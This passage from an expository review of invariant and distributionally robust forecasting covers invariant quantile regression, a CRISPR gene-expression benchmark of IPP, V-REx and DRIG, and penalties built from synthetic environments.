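| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.33 and 0.67 |

Only the coefficient of $X_1$ on its own is stable. At $\gamma = 5$ and equal weights, the structural forecast is the unique minimizer of the objective among linear forecasts, with a value of 2.5. Pooled least squares gives an average risk of 1.11, so the structural forecast is considerably less accurate in training.

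The two principles compare as follows in the linear model. "Mixture" means the forecast with weight $\sigma_Y^2/(\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_2^2)$ on $X_2$ and the rest on $X_1$.

| What differs between environments | Equal squared-error risk | Stable least squares coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| $\sigma_2^2$, with or without $\sigma_1^2$ | $X_1$ | $X_1$ |
| $\sigma_Y^2$, with or without $\sigma_1^2$ | $X_2$ | $X_1$ |
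| $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ | none | $X_1$, unless the two change in proportion |
| $\sigma_1^2$ only | mixture | mixture |

In the last row, the relation between the outcome and both inputs is the same in all training environments, so the training data give neither method a basis for dropping $X_2$.

Fu and Jiang summarise the theory of this estimator. Each input is important, endogenous (its average covariance with the noise is not zero), or neither. Endogenous inputs help predict the noise in training, so ordinary least squares keeps them however large the sample. Assuming the environments differ enough, Fan and colleagues prove that their estimator selects the right inputs, and they bound the error of its coefficients. In their proof, $\gamma$ multiplies the sampling error of the penalty, so a stronger penalty requires more data.

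An older method, invariant causal prediction, tests sets of inputs for stability and outputs a set that, with high probability, contains only causes. This set can be empty, which leaves no inputs to forecast with.

### Invariant quantile regression

Fu and Jiang extend the approach to quantiles. In their model, $\beta^{*\top}X$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the outcome given the stable inputs $X_{S^*}$ in every environment, as in the class of distributions over which $\beta^*$ was the minimax choice. The coefficients and the set $S^*$ may depend on the level $\alpha$, so an input can matter for the 0.9-quantile but not for the median.

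The estimator has the same structure as the one for the mean, with the pinball risk in the first term. For the penalty, Fu and Jiang replace the product of error and input with the derivative of the pinball risk with respect to $\beta_j$, called the quantile score:

$$\mathbb{E}_e\big[(\mathbf{1}\{Y\le\beta^\top X\}-\alpha)\,X_j\big].$$

The score depends on which side of the forecast the outcome falls on, not on how far away it is. In the linear model with normal noise, forecasting the median with $X_1$ gives a pinball risk of 0.40 where $\sigma_Y^2 = 1$ and 0.80 where $\sigma_Y^2 = 4$, but a score of zero in both environments.

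The quantile score can detect endogenous inputs whose covariance with the noise is zero. Suppose the noise $e$ is standard normal and one input is $Z = e^2-1$, which is measured after the outcome and reflects how unusual the case was. The covariance of $Z$ with the noise is zero, and so is its average quantile score at the median. At level 0.9 the average score is $-0.22$, because $Z$ tends to be high when $e$ is above its 0.9-quantile. Fu and Jiang list this sensitivity and a tolerance of heavy-tailed noise among the advantages of their method.

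A zero score is still a weaker condition than the model's. The probability of falling below the forecast could be above $\alpha$ at some inputs and below it at others, and the average product could still be zero. Fu and Jiang suggest also penalising the average product of the indicator term and nonlinear functions of the inputs.

Because the indicator jumps, the objective is hard to minimise numerically. Fu and Jiang smooth the indicator with a kernel, so that it rises gradually from 0 to 1 over a width of about $h$. For a constant forecast, this gives the quantile of the sum of the outcome and a small independent random amount. With a normal kernel and a standard normal outcome, the estimate of the 0.9-quantile is $1.28\sqrt{1+h^2}$. It is 0.025 too high at $h = 0.2$ and 0.006 too high at $h = 0.1$, so halving the width divides the bias by about four.

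The bias depends on the noise, and at $h = 0.2$ it is only 0.013 in an environment where the noise has twice the standard deviation. The correct set of inputs therefore fails the smoothed invariance condition slightly, even with unlimited data. Fu and Jiang prove that the failure is at most a constant times $h^2$, where the constant grows with the steepness of the noise density and shrinks with the density's height at the quantile.

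They then show that the smoothed objective rises at least quadratically near $\beta^*$ if $h$ is small and $\gamma$ exceeds a threshold. The threshold's denominator contains the square of the smallest average score among the endogenous inputs, so weakly endogenous inputs can require a very strong penalty. From the quadratic growth they derive a finite-sample bound on the distance between the estimate and $\beta^*$. The estimator also leaves out the endogenous inputs, and it keeps all the important inputs if their coefficients are not too small.

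These guarantees apply to the global minimum of an objective that depends on which coefficients are zero. With few inputs, Fu and Jiang fit every subset and keep the best. Ten inputs have 1,024 subsets and thirty have about a billion, so for larger problems they use a continuous approximation to this search. On biological data, their method recovered known signalling pathways and found additional effects at particular quantiles. Recovering the known pathways is an outside check on the method, but the additional effects have no such check.

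### Predicting gene expression in perturbed cells

Henzi and colleagues compared several of these estimators on single-cell measurements of ten genes, forecasting one gene's activity from the other nine. The training data had ten environments. One contained 11,485 undisturbed cells. The other nine had between 101 and 552 cells each, and in each of them experimenters had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to perturb one of the nine input genes. More than 400 other environments had perturbations of genes outside the ten. The researchers tested the forecasts on the 50 of these whose distributions differed most from the training data.

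They fitted IPP both as a normal distribution with a linear mean and a log-linear spread and as a neural network that generates random draws of the outcome. The competitors included anchor regression, a version of it for whole distributions, DRIG, and V-REx with a neural network of the same architecture. To compare the methods on squared error, they used the mean of each distribution that IPP forecast.

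IPP had the smallest errors, especially in the worst environments, and its errors varied least between environments. It did better than the methods designed for forecasting the mean, even on squared error. The neural version of IPP had a lower average squared error than V-REx and its errors varied less, although V-REx was trained to make squared error small and equal across environments. For the normal model under the logarithmic score, the test for equal risks selected a penalty between 20 and 30, which also gave small and stable errors in the test environments.

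Henzi and colleagues conclude that fitting a whole distribution can help even when only the mean is of interest. One possible reason is that the normal model divides each squared error by the forecast variance, so cells with highly variable expression have less influence on the estimated mean. Another is that the noise may have differed between environments, in which case equal squared-error risk was the wrong goal for V-REx.

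The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because IPP and V-REx differed both in the loss they minimised and in the risk they equalised. It also used a single data set with one outcome gene. The result is compatible with the special status of squared error, which concerns the forecast that a loss favours when the distribution is known. Another loss can still do better when a method has to estimate that forecast from a few hundred cells.

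### Synthetic environments

*Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* studies forecasting with data from only one environment. It assumes the additive noise model $Y \leftarrow g_0(X) + \varepsilon$, with noise that is independent of $g_0(X)$. Other inputs may depend on the noise, so the data can include effects of the outcome. Under this assumption, the structural function $g_0$ is invariant in the sense described earlier, meaning that its mean squared error is the same at every value of the forecast.

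Checking this directly would mean comparing the risk under every possible reweighting of the data by forecast value. The paper proves that one simple family is enough. For each threshold $s$, the forecaster takes the cases with forecasts up to $s$ and compares their mean squared error with the overall one. A forecast has the invariance property if and only if the two agree at every threshold. The penalty squares the discrepancy

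$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-g(X))^2\,\mathbf{1}\{g(X)\le s\}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(Y-g(X))^2\big]\,P(g(X)\le s)$$

and averages it over thresholds drawn from the distribution of the forecasts. The estimator minimises the risk plus $\lambda$ times this penalty. For a finite $\lambda$, the objective equals a regularised worst case over reweightings of the data by forecast value.

The running example violates the assumption because its noise is correlated with the only input. Among cases where the structural forecast $x$ is at most $-1$, the mean squared error is 1.98, compared with 1 overall. The conditional mean $1.8x$ has the smallest risk and a mean squared error of 0.36 at every threshold, so the method would select it at any $\lambda$. Reweighting by the forecast does not change the distribution of $Y$ given $X$, so the synthetic environments cannot reproduce an intervention that breaks the link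 between input and noise.

The assumption alone does not identify $g_0$ either. In the linear model with normal noise, the forecast $X_1$ and the least squares forecast from $X_1$ and $X_2$ both have the invariance property within a single environment, and the least squares forecast has a lower risk. The paper therefore adds an orthogonality condition, under which $g_0$ is the unique risk minimiser among the invariant forecasts. The estimator is then consistent, and the paper gives a rate of convergence. It also derives a goodness-of-fit test for the invariance property. A rejection is evidence against the forecast, but passing the test does not show that a forecast is structural, since the least squares forecast in the normal example would also pass.

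With several real environments, the forecaster can compute the penalty separately in each. Each comparison is then within one environment, so differences in noise variance between environments do not penalize the structural forecast. In the linear model with $\sigma_Y^2$ equal to 1 in one environment and 4 in the other, $X_1$ is the only non-constant linear forecast that has the invariance property in both, whereas V-REx would select $X_2$. The paper combines this penalty with DRIG, which covers the shifts seen between the environments. On a large data set of human cells with CRISPR perturbations, the combination had the lowest worst-case error in most settings.
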